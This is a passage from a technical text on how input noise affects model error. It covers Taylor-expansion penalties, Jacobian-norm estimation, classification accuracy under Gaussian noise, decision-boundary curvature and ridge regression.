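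Other researchers reached the same expansion by adding noise to the training inputs, since the average over the noise is the same for training and test examples. Matsuoka (1992), in *Noise injection into inputs in back-propagation learning*, concluded that training with noisy inputs amounts to reducing the network's sensitivity. In *A comment on noise injection into inputs in backpropagation* (Chandran and Matsuoka, 1994), Chandran objected to an assumption behind the sensitivity formula, and Matsuoka accepted the objection. Grandvalet and Canu (1995), in *Comments on "Noise injection into inputs in back propagation learning"*, then corrected both the calculations and the conclusions.

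Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, credits Webb with the correct formula and attributes Matsuoka's error to an inconsistent Taylor expansion that mishandled the second-order terms. Such errors are easy to make, because cutting off the expansion of $f$ after its linear part and then squaring keeps $(\nabla f\cdot\delta)^2$ but loses $(f-y)\,\delta^\top H\delta$, which is of the same order in $\delta$. Reed and Marks (1999), in *Neural Smithing*, use this linear approximation in their main text and obtain only the slope term. They give the second-order version in an appendix.

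### Why the curvature term vanishes for the best model

Bishop showed that the slope term is still enough for a sufficiently flexible model trained on plenty of data. Let $f_\star(x)$ again be the average target at $x$.

1. Without input noise, the squared error is lowest at $f = f_\star$.
2. The two noise terms are proportional to $\sigma^2$, so they move the best model only slightly, to $f = f_\star + O(\sigma^2)$.
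3. The target enters the curvature term only through $f - y$. Averaging over the label noise at each input replaces $y$ with $f_\star$, so the term equals $\sigma^2E[(f - f_\star)\,\Delta f]$.
4. At the best model, $f - f_\star$ is itself of order $\sigma^2$. The curvature term is therefore of order $\sigma^4$, like the terms already neglected.

Only the average residual $f - y$ at each input needs to be small, so individual residuals can remain large. Dropping the curvature term leaves $R_0 + \sigma^2E\|\nabla f\|^2$, the clean error plus a Tikhonov penalty, meaning a penalty on the squared size of a function or its derivatives. This form is also much safer to minimise than the full expansion, which has no lower bound because a training algorithm could keep reducing it by making the curvature larger wherever its sign is opposite to the residual's.

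Bishop also states that the same function minimises the error with and without the curvature term, which is true only to leading order. The curvature term is negligible at the minimum, but it changes with $f$ there, so including it moves the minimum by an amount of order $\sigma^2$.

For the sine-wave model $c\sin(kx)$ with target $\sin(kx)$, the exact perturbed error is lowest at $c = \exp(-k^2\sigma^2/2)$, or about $1 - \tfrac12k^2\sigma^2$. With the slope penalty alone, the minimum is at $c = 1/(1+k^2\sigma^2)$, or about $1 - k^2\sigma^2$, which is twice as much shrinkage. At $k\sigma = 0.5$ the two amplitudes are 0.88 and 0.80. Using the second amplitude raises the perturbed error only from 0.111 to 0.114, because the error is flat near its minimum. *The Effects of Adding Noise During Backpropagation Training on a Generalization Performance* (An, 1996) describes the penalties from input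 noise as "related to, but distinct from" those used in regularisation.

### When a fixed model fits badly

The argument concerns the minimum of the noisy error over a flexible class of functions. A trained model may be far from that minimum because it is too simple, it had too little training data, or the data have changed since training. Its curvature term can then be as large as its slope term.

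Suppose the target is $x^2$, where $x$ has mean 0 and variance 1, and compare the models $x^2 + 1$ and $x^2 - 1$. Both have a clean error of 1 and a sensitivity of 4, and both curve upward with second derivative 2, so noise raises the average output of each. The first model's output is too high even without noise, so its error rises to $1 + 6\sigma^2 + 3\sigma^4$. The second model's output is too low, and the upward shift partly corrects it, so its error rises only to $1 + 2\sigma^2 + 3\sigma^4$. For small noise, the first model's error rises three times as fast as the second's, even though the two have the same clean error and sensitivity.

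Rifai, Glorot and colleagues (2011) make the same point about training in *Adding noise to the input of a model trained with a regularized objective*. If predictions are too high or too low on average, the curvature terms may not cancel, and minimising the noisy error may encourage very large curvature.

For such models, the coefficient of the curvature term matters. Bishop's equation 11 has an extra factor of ½ on this term, in addition to the overall ½ from his definition of the error. Neither direct expansion nor Rifai and colleagues' second-order formula gives the extra factor. For $x^2 + 1$ at $\sigma = 0.1$, the correct formula gives 1.060 and the printed one gives 1.050, while the exact error is 1.0603. The extra factor does not affect Bishop's conclusion, because the curvature term vanishes in his analysis with or without it.

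### The cross-entropy version

Most classifiers train on cross-entropy instead of squared error. With two classes, let $f(x)$ be the predicted probability that the label $y$ is 1. The loss is $\ell = -y\ln f - (1-y)\ln(1-f)$, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the actual label. For any smooth loss, the same expansion gives

$$E_\delta\,\ell(f(x+\delta), y) \approx \ell + \tfrac12\sigma^2\big[\ell''\,\|\nabla f\|^2 + \ell'\,\Delta f\big],$$

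where primes denote derivatives with respect to $f$. Squared error has $\ell'' = 2$ and $\ell' = 2(f-y)$, which recovers the earlier formula. Cross-entropy has

$$\ell' = \frac{f-y}{f(1-f)}, \qquad \ell'' = \frac{y}{f^2} + \frac{1-y}{(1-f)^2}.$$

If the predicted probabilities are correct, $y$ averages to $f$ at each input. Then $\ell'$ averages to zero, which removes the curvature term, and $\ell''$ averages to $1/f + 1/(1-f) = 1/(f(1-f))$. The expected loss therefore rises by about

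$$\tfrac12\sigma^2\,E\left[\frac{\|\nabla f\|^2}{f(1-f)}\right],$$

which agrees with Bishop's result.

The weight $1/(f(1-f))$ is 4 at $f = 0.5$ and about 101 at $f = 0.99$. It is large for confident predictions because the loss depends on the logarithm of a probability. A fall from 0.99 to 0.98 doubles the probability given to the other class, whereas a fall from 0.50 to 0.49 changes each class's probability by only 2%. The weight is also the reciprocal of the variance of a binary label that equals 1 with probability $f$ and 0 otherwise.

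This does not make confident predictions especially fragile, because their probabilities usually have very small slopes. Most two-class networks compute a score $a(x)$ and convert it with the logistic function, $f = 1/(1+e^{-a})$. The slopes are then related by $\nabla f = f(1-f)\nabla a$, so

$$\frac{\|\nabla f\|^2}{f(1-f)} = f(1-f)\,\|\nabla a\|^2.$$

The weight on the score's squared slope, $f(1-f)$, is largest at $f = 0.5$, where it is 0.25, and falls to about 0.01 at $f = 0.99$. The full expansion is also simpler in terms of the score, with an expected rise of $\tfrac12\sigma^2E[f(1-f)\|\nabla a\|^2 + (f-y)\Delta a]$. In logistic regression the score is linear, so $\Delta a = 0$ and the curvature term vanishes even if the model fits badly.

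### Where the expansion breaks

The expansion uses derivatives at the clean input, so it fails when the noise moves the input too far for those derivatives to describe the function. For the perfect sine-wave model, it predicts an error of $\tfrac12k^2\sigma^2$. This gives 0.125 at $k\sigma = 0.5$, close to the true error of 0.118, but 2.0 at $k\sigma = 2$, where the true error is 0.865. The prediction stays within 10 per cent of the true error up to $k\sigma \approx 0.62$, where the standard deviation of the noise is about a tenth of a period.

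Higher-order terms do not help much at strong noise. At $k\sigma = 2$, successive approximations give 2.0, 0, 1.33, 0.67 and 0.93 before they settle. Published higher-order formulas also need checking. Rifai and colleagues give the squared second derivatives a coefficient of $\sigma^4/4$, but for a single input it should be $3\sigma^4/4$, because the fourth moment of Gaussian noise is $3\sigma^4$.

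*Noise Injection* (Grandvalet, Canu and Boucheron, 1997) connects Gaussian noise to the heat equation. If the clean loss at each input were a temperature, the average noisy loss would be the temperature after heat had diffused for a time proportional to $\sigma^2$. The second-order formula uses only the initial rate of diffusion, so its accuracy depends on how smooth the network is over the whole region the noise reaches, not just at the data points.

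The second derivatives of a ReLU network are zero almost everywhere, so automatic differentiation gives a curvature term of zero. But the slope jumps at the boundaries between the network's linear pieces, and noise that crosses a boundary still shifts the average output.

Suppose the model is $f(x) = |x|$, which two ReLU units can represent, with $x$ uniform between −1 and 1 and a target of $|x| - 1$. Without noise, the output is 1 too high everywhere, so the clean error is 1, and the slope term raises the predicted error to $1 + \sigma^2$. At $\sigma = 0.1$ this prediction is 1.010, but the true error is 1.0195, so the slope term leaves out almost half of the rise. The rest comes from inputs near zero, where noise raises the average output. With one input coordinate, each point where the slope changes abruptly adds $\sigma^2$ times the density of the data there, the average residual and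 the jump in slope, which here is $\sigma^2 \times \tfrac12 \times 1 \times 2 = \sigma^2$.

At a single input, the expansion is exact for a ReLU network as long as the noise keeps the input within one linear piece of the network. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) relies on the same condition for noise in a network's weights, choosing $\sigma$ small enough that, with high probability, no ReLU unit switches on or off.

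A simple check is to measure $(R_\sigma - R_0)/\sigma^2$ at two noise levels, one double the other. If the expansion is accurate at both, the ratios should be nearly equal. For the sine wave with $k = 1$, they are 0.49 and 0.47 at $\sigma = 0.25$ and 0.5, but 0.39 and 0.22 at $\sigma = 1$ and 2.

### Estimating the Jacobian norm from random directions

For a model with one output, one backward pass (the procedure that computes gradients in training) gives $\nabla f(x)$ exactly. For a model with $C$ outputs, computing the full Jacobian $J$ takes $C$ backward passes, or 1,000 per image for the usual ImageNet classes. The slope term depends only on the sum of the squared entries of $J$, $\|J\|_F^2$, and random directions give an estimate of this sum with much less computation.

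Draw a random vector $v$ with one entry per output, where the entries are uncorrelated with mean 0 and variance 1. One backward pass from the weighted sum of outputs $v \cdot f(x)$ gives $v^\top J$. Its squared length has the right average:

$$E\,\|v^\top J\|^2 = E\big[v^\top JJ^\top v\big] = \mathrm{tr}(JJ^\top) = \|J\|_F^2.$$

This is Hutchinson's estimator. Suppose two outputs have gradients $(3, 0)$ and $(4, 0)$, so the true value is $3^2 + 4^2 = 25$. If each entry of $v$ is randomly +1 or −1, the combined gradient has length 7 or 1, and the estimates 49 and 1 average to 25. If the gradients were $(3, 0)$ and $(0, 4)$, every draw would give exactly 25. With random signs, errors therefore come only from overlap between the gradients of different outputs. *Jacobian Regularization Stabilizes Long-Term Integration of Neural Differential Equations* (2026) notes that normally distributed entries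 also work, but that random signs give the lowest variance.

The random vector can instead have one entry per input, since $E\|Jv\|^2$ also equals $\|J\|_F^2$. *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data* (2026) prefers vectors in the output space, because the backward pass reuses the forward pass already computed, while the software function for the input-space version runs another one.

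*Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization* (Hoffman, Roberts and Yaida, 2019) uses shorter random vectors, of length 1, so the average must be multiplied by the number of classes, $C$. The paper's algorithm includes this factor, but its printed formula for the sample estimate omits it. For a ten-class problem, the printed formula therefore gives an answer ten times too small.

The error of the estimate is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of random vectors. *Jacobian-Adaptive Weighting for Stability* (2026) warns that an estimate from a single vector varies considerably at any one input, but averaging over many inputs reduces this variance. Hoffman and colleagues trained a handwritten-digit network in batches of 100 images and found that using one vector per image gave almost the same results as the exact calculation. Training took about 1.3 times as long as it did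 without the Jacobian term, and at most about twice as long in their other tests.

*Nuclear Norm Regularization for Deep Learning* (2024) uses finite differences to estimate $\sigma^2\|J\|_F^2$ without computing derivatives. It averages $\|f(x+\delta) - f(x)\|^2$, which needs only forward passes. That average equals the squared shift plus the noise variance, so it measures the actual response at noise level $\sigma$, whereas the random-direction estimate measures the limit as $\sigma$ approaches zero.

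In *Diagnosing JEPA World Models with Action-Conditioned Predictive Consistency*, An, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared the two estimates on world models, networks that predict how an environment will respond to a robot's or agent's actions. Their Jacobian covers the whole path from the camera images to eight steps of predictions. In each of four control tasks, both estimates were lower for a model trained on images with added Gaussian noise than for one trained on clean images. The estimates agree on which model is less sensitive, but this is weaker evidence than agreement on the size of the difference.

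The same study also shows that low sensitivity to noise does not by itself make a model accurate. An and colleagues removed a training term that keeps the model's internal representations apart, and the representations collapsed almost to a single point. The resulting model responded least to noise of the four versions tested, but succeeded in only 33 per cent of clean trials, compared with 96 to 99 per cent for the others.

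### Measured error curves

Levene and Harris measured how error grows well beyond the small-noise range. They raised $\sigma$ from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01, where 1 means noise as large as a feature's own spread, and divided their 95 per cent error level by the clean error. To each set of results they fitted a Gompertz curve, an S-shaped curve that starts slowly, steepens and then levels off:

$$D + (A - D)\exp\big(-e^{-b(\sigma - c)}\big).$$

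$A$ is the curve's ceiling, $D$ is its floor, $b$ is the growth rate, and $c$ is the noise level at which the curve is steepest. Besides the three classification tasks, they used two small regression tasks, each with one input and 31 examples. One was to predict cancer death rates from the year, and the other was to predict influenza vaccination rates from a position in a sequence. They tested each regression network on the same data they had used to train it.

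The table gives values from the fitted curves with noise on every numeric feature. Errors are multiples of the clean error.

| Data set | Noise level at which error doubles | Error at $\sigma = 1$ | Fitted ceiling | Robustness index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer deaths | 0.05 | 94 | 242 | 0.99 |
| Influenza vaccination | 0.07 | 52 | 93 | 0.66 |
| Breast cancer | 0.30 | 5.2 | 10.1 | 0.40 |
| Heart disease | not reached | 1.9 | 2.2 | 0.28 |
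| Handwritten digits | 0.15 | 29 | 31 | 0.17 |

The fitted curves explain more than 99 per cent of the variation in every case, but they are less reliable at both ends. The curves for handwritten digits and breast cancer both start too low. The digits curve starts at 0.63 times the clean error, which hardly affects the overall fit because the curve later reaches 29 times the clean error. It also starts with a positive slope, whereas the expansion predicts a flat start followed by growth in proportion to $\sigma^2$. The slope term is therefore better estimated from the raw measurements at low noise.

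For large noise, the ceiling on the cancer-deaths network's error is an extrapolation, since the curve is still near its steepest point at $\sigma = 1$. The network uses ReLU units and has an unbounded output, so its error may never level off. Levelling off is more plausible for the classifiers, because their predicted probabilities must lie between 0 and 1.

Levene and Harris also added noise to each pixel with a probability of one quarter. This cuts the average squared noise to a quarter, so the second-order formula predicts that the error will double at twice the noise level required when every pixel is noisy, or about 0.31 for the digits. On the fitted curve, the error doubles at 0.46, and the formula does not explain this gap.

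Their robustness index, in the last column, is higher for curves that rise later relative to their own ceilings. It ranks the cancer-deaths network as the most robust, although that network's error doubles first and grows the most. The index removes the height of each curve before comparing them, so it reflects the shape of the rise and not how much accuracy is lost.

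## Classification: how noise carries inputs across the decision boundary

A classifier computes a score for each class and predicts the class with the highest score. Input noise changes the prediction only if it carries the input across the decision boundary, where two classes tie for the highest score. Large changes in the scores can therefore leave accuracy unchanged, and small changes can reduce it a lot if many inputs lie close to the boundary.

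### Counting the answers that change

Write $A_0$ for the share of correct answers on clean inputs and $A_\sigma$ for the share on noisy ones. Inputs that the classifier gets right both times add equally to both shares, and inputs that it gets wrong both times add to neither. The loss of accuracy is therefore

$$A_0 - A_\sigma = P(\text{right} \to \text{wrong}) - P(\text{wrong} \to \text{right}).$$

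If noise turns 12 per cent of answers from right to wrong and 3 per cent from wrong to right, accuracy falls by 9 percentage points. This subtraction is exact for every classifier and every kind of noise. With three or more classes, noise can also change one wrong answer to another, which does not affect accuracy.

Squared error splits into a part from the average output and a part from the scatter around it, and more scatter always means more error. Classification error has no such split, and its average over inputs can stay the same when the model's answers become much less consistent. Suppose there are two classes, and a minority $v$ of an input's noisy copies get a different answer from the rest. The error at that input is $v$ if the majority answer is right and $1 - v$ if it is wrong. Two inputs with $v = 0.2$, one of each kind, have errors of 0.2 and 0.8. Raising $v$ to 0.4 for both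 changes the errors to 0.4 and 0.6, and the average stays at 0.5.

Statisticians met this problem when extending the bias-variance decomposition to classification, with random training sets in place of random noise. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) uses a version in which the variance is multiplied by +1 or −1, depending on the example, and points out that the error then can't be split into an average bias plus an average variance. According to *A unifying approach on bias and variance analysis for classification* (2021), the statistician Gareth James argued that no decomposition can both add up to the error and keep the usual meanings of its terms. His own version adds up, but its "variance effect" can be negative. *A Unified Bias-Variance Decomposition and its Applications* lists flaws in other proposals, including one whose variance can be zero even when the predictions fluctuate.

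Label noise reduces the effect of variance on the error. A formula in *Optimal Linear Combination of Classifiers* (2021) multiplies that effect by $1 - 2B$, where $B$ is the lowest error that any classifier could achieve at a given input. If 10 per cent of the labels at an input differ from the most common label, and noise changes a correct majority answer 20 per cent of the time, the error rises from 10 to 26 per cent. The increase is 16 points rather than 20 because some of the changed answers match the less common labels.

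### The error rate for a flat boundary

A linear classifier for two classes computes a score $w \cdot x + b$ and answers according to its sign, so its boundary is flat. Let $r$ be the distance from a clean input to the boundary, with a positive sign if the input is on the correct side and a negative sign if it is not. Only the part of the noise along $w$ brings the input closer to the boundary or takes it further away. That part is Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$, and the classifier errs when it exceeds $r$ in the direction of the boundary. The error probability is therefore

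$$P(\text{error}) = \Phi(-r/\sigma),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below $z$. An input one standard deviation inside its correct region gets a wrong answer 16 per cent of the time. At two standard deviations this falls to 2.3 per cent, and at three to 0.13 per cent. For an input one standard deviation on the wrong side, the error probability is 84 per cent, so noise corrects the answer in 16 per cent of draws.

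Averaging $\Phi(-r/\sigma)$ over the test set gives the noisy error rate. For small noise, only inputs within a few $\sigma$ of the boundary matter. If $p(r)$ is the density of the signed distance $r$, noise changes about $0.4\,\sigma\,p(0)$ of all answers from right to wrong and nearly the same fraction from wrong to right. The net loss of accuracy is about $\tfrac12\sigma^2 p'(0)$, which is positive when inputs become more common towards the correct side. Mild noise can therefore change many individual answers with little effect on accuracy.

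For correlated noise, $\sigma$ becomes the standard deviation of the noise along $w$. Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform $\ell_p$ and Gaussian noise*, derive the corresponding bounds for any covariance.

With more than two classes, each rival class has its own boundary. Suppose a noisy copy has a 10 per cent chance of crossing each of two flat boundaries. The chance of a correct answer is 81 per cent if the boundaries are perpendicular, 90 per cent if they coincide, and 80 per cent if they are parallel on opposite sides of the input. *Characterizing Data Point Vulnerability via Average-Case Robustness* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2023) gives an exact formula that accounts for these angles, using a Gaussian distribution function with one dimension per rival class.

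### Mean margin and spread for other models

For a nonlinear model, the useful quantity is the margin, the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other. The answer is right when the margin is positive. Over the noise, the margin has some mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$. If its distribution is roughly Gaussian, then

$$P(\text{correct}) \approx \Phi(m/s).$$

The mean $m$ is the clean margin plus the smoothing shift, and $s^2$ is the noise variance of the margin. Both quantities also appear in the exact split for squared error, but here they enter as a ratio.

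The effect of extra variance depends on the sign of $m$. Increasing $s$ from 0.5 to 2 lowers the chance of a correct answer from 98 to 69 per cent when $m = 1$, but raises it from 2 to 31 per cent when $m = -1$. In both cases the chance moves towards one half. More variance helps an input whose mean margin is negative because it makes the unusual draws that produce the right answer more likely.

Friedman (1997), in *On Bias, Variance, 0/1—Loss, and the Curse-of-Dimensionality*, derived the same formula for variation over training sets. He used it to explain why simple methods with badly biased probability estimates often classify well. They need only an average estimate on the correct side of the threshold and a low variance. The same is true for input noise in a two-class problem. If smoothing lowers the average probability of the correct class from 0.9 to 0.6, it may not change any answers,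 but a shift from 0.55 to 0.45 moves the average to the wrong side of the threshold.

The Gaussian approximation can fail when the margin curves strongly. If the margin under noise is $1 - z^2$, with $z$ a standard Gaussian variable, its mean is zero and the formula predicts 50 per cent correct answers. The true figure is 68 per cent, because the margin is positive whenever $z$ lies between −1 and 1. The approximation usually works better with raw scores than with probabilities, which cluster near 0 and 1 for confident predictions. In Forouzesh and colleagues' comparison of four architectures, output variance had a correlation of 0.65 with test loss when they measured it from raw scores, but only 0.38 when they measured it from probabilities.

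Han and colleagues used trained networks to test two quick estimates of how often a noisy copy of an input keeps the clean prediction. The first uses the margins and gradients at the clean input. For two classes, it is $\Phi(M/(\sigma\|\nabla M\|))$, where $M$ is the clean margin. The second uses the margins and gradients of the smoothed model. The chance of keeping the clean prediction equals the chance of a correct answer only if the clean prediction is right.

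On a CIFAR-10 network, both estimates were accurate for small noise and became less accurate as $\sigma$ grew. The smoothed version was slightly better. Both estimates stayed accurate at higher noise levels for networks trained with a penalty on the gradient, probably because such networks are closer to linear around each input. For 50 images at $\sigma = 0.1$, Han and colleagues needed 20 minutes on a graphics processor to sample 10,000 noisy copies per image, while the two estimates took 2 and 6 seconds. The network's predictions under noise were considerably more stable for frogs than for aeroplanes, a difference that a single accuracy figure would not show.

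### Two Gaussian classes

The best rule for clean inputs can be a poor rule for noisy ones. In one example, two equally common classes are centred at $(1, 0.5)$ and $(-1, -0.5)$. Within each class, the two features are independent and Gaussian, with standard deviations of 1 and 0.1.

Consider a linear rule that answers according to the sign of $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$. With $c_i$ for the coordinates of the first centre and $v_i$ for the feature variances, its accuracy under noise is

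$$A_\sigma = \Phi\left(\frac{w_1c_1 + w_2c_2}{\sqrt{w_1^2(v_1+\sigma^2) + w_2^2(v_2+\sigma^2)}}\right).$$

The best weights are proportional to $c_i/(v_i + \sigma^2)$. Noise adds the same variance $\sigma^2$ to each feature, so it matters most for features whose own variance $v_i$ is small.

On clean inputs, the best weights are in the ratio 1 to 50. The second feature is very precise, with class centres five standard deviations either side of zero. A rule with these weights makes about one error in six million. At $\sigma = 1$, the noise is ten times as large as the second feature's own spread, and the same rule's accuracy falls to about 70 per cent. The best weights at this noise level are almost equal.

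| Weight on feature 2, with weight 1 on feature 1 | Clean accuracy | Accuracy at $\sigma = 1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 50 (best on clean inputs) | almost 100% | 69.7% |
| 5 | 99.9% | 74.9% |
| 2 | 97.5% | 79.2% |
| 0.99 (best at $\sigma = 1$) | 93.2% | 80.6% |
| 0 | 84.1% | 76.0% |

The first gains in noisy accuracy come with little loss of clean accuracy. Cutting the weight from 50 to 5 raises noisy accuracy by 5 points and lowers clean accuracy by 0.1 points. Cutting it from 2 to 0.99 raises noisy accuracy by only 1.4 points and lowers clean accuracy by 4.3. Ignoring the second feature altogether is a mistake at both noise levels, because that feature still carries some information under noise. Linear regression has a similar trade-off curve, with squared error in place of accuracy.

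The noise-optimal rule works by moving the boundary further from each class centre, from a distance of 0.52 under the clean-optimal rule to 1.06. Because the two classes are Gaussian with the same spread, no curved boundary would beat either rule at the noise level for which that rule is optimal.

For the noise-optimal rule, noise with $\sigma = 1$ turns 15.1 per cent of answers from right to wrong and 2.6 per cent from wrong to right, so accuracy falls by 12.5 percentage points. At $\sigma = 0.1$ the shares are 0.8 and 0.6 per cent, and accuracy falls by 0.2 points.

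The trade-off comes from the unequal feature variances. If both features have variance $v$, the best weights are proportional to $c_i/(v + \sigma^2)$, which is the same direction at every noise level, so the same rule is best for clean and noisy inputs. Noise still lowers accuracy, from 98.7 to 84.1 per cent at $\sigma = 1$ when both standard deviations are 0.5, but no other rule does better in either case. Unequal variances also create no trade-off if the class centres differ in only one feature, since the other feature is then useless with or without noise.

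### From the error rate to the nearest error

If the boundary is flat and a classifier errs on a fraction $p$ of an image's noisy copies, the distance from the image to the nearest error is $-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$, or $2.33\,\sigma$ for an error rate of 1 per cent. This distance does not depend on the input dimension $d$, because a noise vector of length $\sigma\sqrt d$ typically moves an image only about $\sigma$ towards or away from a flat boundary. For a CIFAR-10 image at $\sigma = 0.1$, the noise vector has a length of about 5.54 but typically moves the image only about 0.1 in that direction.

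In 2019, Ford and colleagues used this relation to argue that adversarial examples need no special explanation, because image classifiers make some errors under Gaussian noise, and a flat boundary that produced those errors would have to pass very close to the clean images. To test this, they found the noise level for each image at which a network misclassified 1 per cent of the noisy copies. They then searched for the nearest error with projected gradient descent, an attack that repeatedly follows the gradient towards a wrong answer.

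The experiments covered networks with ordinary training and with noise augmentation on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and an adversarially trained network on CIFAR-10. For most images, the nearest error was at roughly the distance that a flat boundary predicts. The adversarially trained network deviated most, with errors further away than predicted. The attack used to find the errors can miss closer ones, so the measured distances are upper limits. The search went no further than a distance of 1.

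The agreement can be rough for individual images. For one ImageNet photograph at $\sigma = 0.08$, the network mistook 0.1 per cent of noisy copies for a miniature poodle. A flat boundary would put the nearest such error at 0.246, and the attack found one at 0.189. When the attack could target any wrong class, it found an error at 0.024. For a CIFAR-10 image, Ford and colleagues report an error rate of 0.21 per cent at $\sigma = 0.04$ and a predicted distance of 0.081. But their formula gives 0.115 for that rate, and a distance of 0.081 would imply a rate of 2.1 per cent. The attack found an error at 0.159.

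A second result in the same paper holds for boundaries of any shape. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality implies that at least half of the noisy copies lie within $-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$ of an error if the error rate $p$ in noise is below one half. For a given error rate, the noisy copies are farthest from errors when the boundary is flat, and the five networks tested came close to this limit. The inequality applies to distances from the noisy copies, so it does not guarantee an error near the clean image.

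One exception to this pattern was an adversarially trained classifier of handwritten digits. It withstood small worst-case changes, but its accuracy with noise of $\sigma = 0.3$ was 78.2 per cent, against 96.9 per cent for an ordinary network. Earlier work suggests that it had learned to convert pixels to black or white at a threshold, which removes small changes to every pixel but not large changes to some of them.

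The ImageNet results also show a trade-off like the one in the two-class example. Noise augmentation up to $\sigma = 0.4$ reduced clean accuracy from 75.9 to 74.2 per cent and raised accuracy on a benchmark of Gaussian-noise corruptions from 40.3 to 67.5 per cent. The 67.5 per cent figure fell to 40.3 per cent when Ford and colleagues used the benchmark's published JPEG files, in which compression slightly alters the noise.

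Some theory supports the comparison with linear models. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) proves that convolutional networks with random weights have errors at a distance of about $\|x\|/\sqrt d$ from an input $x$, the same scale as for a random linear classifier. The proof covers networks of fixed depth whose layers do not widen too quickly, but not trained weights.

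### How flat the boundary has to be

In high dimensions, even a slight curve in the boundary matters. Noise moves an input about $\sigma\sqrt d$ parallel to the boundary, and over that distance a boundary with radius of curvature $R$ in every direction bends by about $\sigma^2d/(2R)$. For CIFAR-10 images at $\sigma = 0.1$ and $R = 100$, the bend is 0.15, which is more than the noise typically moves the input towards the boundary. An input at distance 0.233 would have a 1 per cent error rate with a flat boundary. If the boundary curves around the input, the error rate is about 21 per cent, and if it curves away, about 0.006 per cent. This is the smoothing shift again, since the curve changes the average margin.

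In *Robustness of classifiers*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) had already proved that the $\sqrt d$ factor between random and worst-case perturbations also holds for curved boundaries if their curvature is small enough. For CIFAR-10 images, the proof requires a radius of curvature at least 15,000 times the image's distance from the boundary. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, and they report that the $\sqrt d$ estimate fitted trained image networks well. Franceschi and colleagues replaced the curvature limit with the more direct condition that the boundary near an input lies between two parallel planes.

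How flat the boundary looks also depends on the cross-section. The review *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) shows cross-sections of one network's boundary near a single image. The boundary is strongly curved in some and flat in others, and in a cross-section along two random directions it is very far from the image.

Later measurements found decision boundaries that were clearly not flat. Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, trained networks to distinguish pairs of image classes. For each image on which a gradient-based attack could fool the network, they drew 2,000 random perturbations from a ball whose radius was a multiple of the length of the smallest successful attack. For a typical pair of CIFAR-10 classes, at least one draw fooled the network on 2.6 per cent of test images when the radius was five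 times that length, and on 41 per cent when it was ten times.

Sutton and colleagues conclude that random noise is an inefficient way to find adversarial weaknesses. Their figures also provide a test of whether the decision boundary is flat. If it were flat and at the attack's distance, even the larger random perturbations would succeed on only about 0.003 per cent of CIFAR-10 images. The measured share was higher, so either the attack missed much closer errors or the boundary bends towards the images. For Fashion-MNIST, a set of 784-pixel pictures of clothing, a flat boundary predicts 99 per cent success for perturbations ten times the attack's length, but the measured share was 57 per cent. Missed errors cannot explain this, because a closer flat boundary would make the predicted share even higher. The boundary probably bends away from many of those images.

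Bell, Glickenstein and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Classification*, measured the largest noise level at which at least 70 per cent of noisy copies keep an image's predicted class. If the boundary is flat, this level should fall steadily to zero as an image approaches it and rise at the same rate on the other side. On a path from a goldfinch photograph to an adversarial copy, the level dropped abruptly at the boundary, which suggests that the boundary curves around the adversarial region. Averaged over many goldfinch images and attacks on the VGG16 network, the level was 0.0146 for the originals and 0.0011 for the adversarial copies. These averages are weaker evidence of curvature than the path, because an attack may stop just past the boundary, where the level would be low even if the boundary were flat.

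Even a small network can have an error region too complicated to describe with one plane. *Over-Conservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation* (2021) examined a digit classifier with two layers of 20 units and found that covering its error region took a huge number of half-spaces, each starting at the most probable error that the previous ones had left out.

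The flat approximation has a better record in structural engineering, where it is called the first-order reliability method. *Decision-theoretic reliability sensitivity* (2021) explains that engineers find the most likely combination of conditions that causes failure, measure its distance $\beta$ from the average in standard deviations, and estimate the failure probability as $\Phi(-\beta)$. *Label-free physics-informed strength reduction and a neural operator* (2026) applied the method to the collapse of earth slopes, using three fast approximations of the slope model. The estimated failure probabilities were 10.9, 10.7 and 13.0 per cent, all within the uncertainty range of direct simulation. Five patterns of variation in the soil accounted for 78 per cent of the squared distance to failure, so the problem had far fewer important directions than an image has pixels.

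## The trade-off curve in linear regression

For linear regression, a short calculation gives the whole trade-off curve between clean and perturbed error. A linear model has no smoothing shift, so its perturbed error is its clean error plus the variance that the input noise causes in its output.

### The best model for noisy inputs

Let the model be $f(x) = v \cdot x$, where the inputs have mean zero and covariance matrix $\Sigma$. We omit the intercept because input noise does not affect it. Let $w$ be the coefficients that minimize the clean error, and let $\tau^2$ be that minimum error. If the average target is linear in the inputs, $\tau^2$ is the variance of the label noise. Otherwise, it also includes the error from the part of the average target that no linear model can fit.

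At $w$ the residual is uncorrelated with the inputs, so any other coefficients $v$ have the clean error

$$R_0(v) = \tau^2 + (v-w)^\top\Sigma\,(v-w).$$

The perturbed error adds only the noise variance, with no curvature term:

$$R_\sigma(v) = R_0(v) + \sigma^2\|v\|^2.$$

Setting the gradient of $R_\sigma$ to zero gives $\Sigma(v-w) + \sigma^2 v = 0$, and therefore

$$v = (\Sigma + \sigma^2 I)^{-1}\Sigma w.$$

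Ordinary least squares on the noisy inputs gives the same result, because noise raises the covariance of the inputs from $\Sigma$ to $\Sigma + \sigma^2 I$ but leaves their covariance with the target at $\Sigma w$.

Ridge regression minimises the average squared error plus a penalty $\alpha\|v\|^2$. The best model for noisy inputs is therefore the one that ridge regression fits to clean inputs with $\alpha = \sigma^2$, the noise variance. Ullah and Welsh (2024), in *On the effect of noise on fitting linear regression models*, trace this interpretation back to Webb and Bishop. If the software sums the squared errors over $n$ examples instead of averaging them, the equivalent setting is $\alpha = n\sigma^2$.

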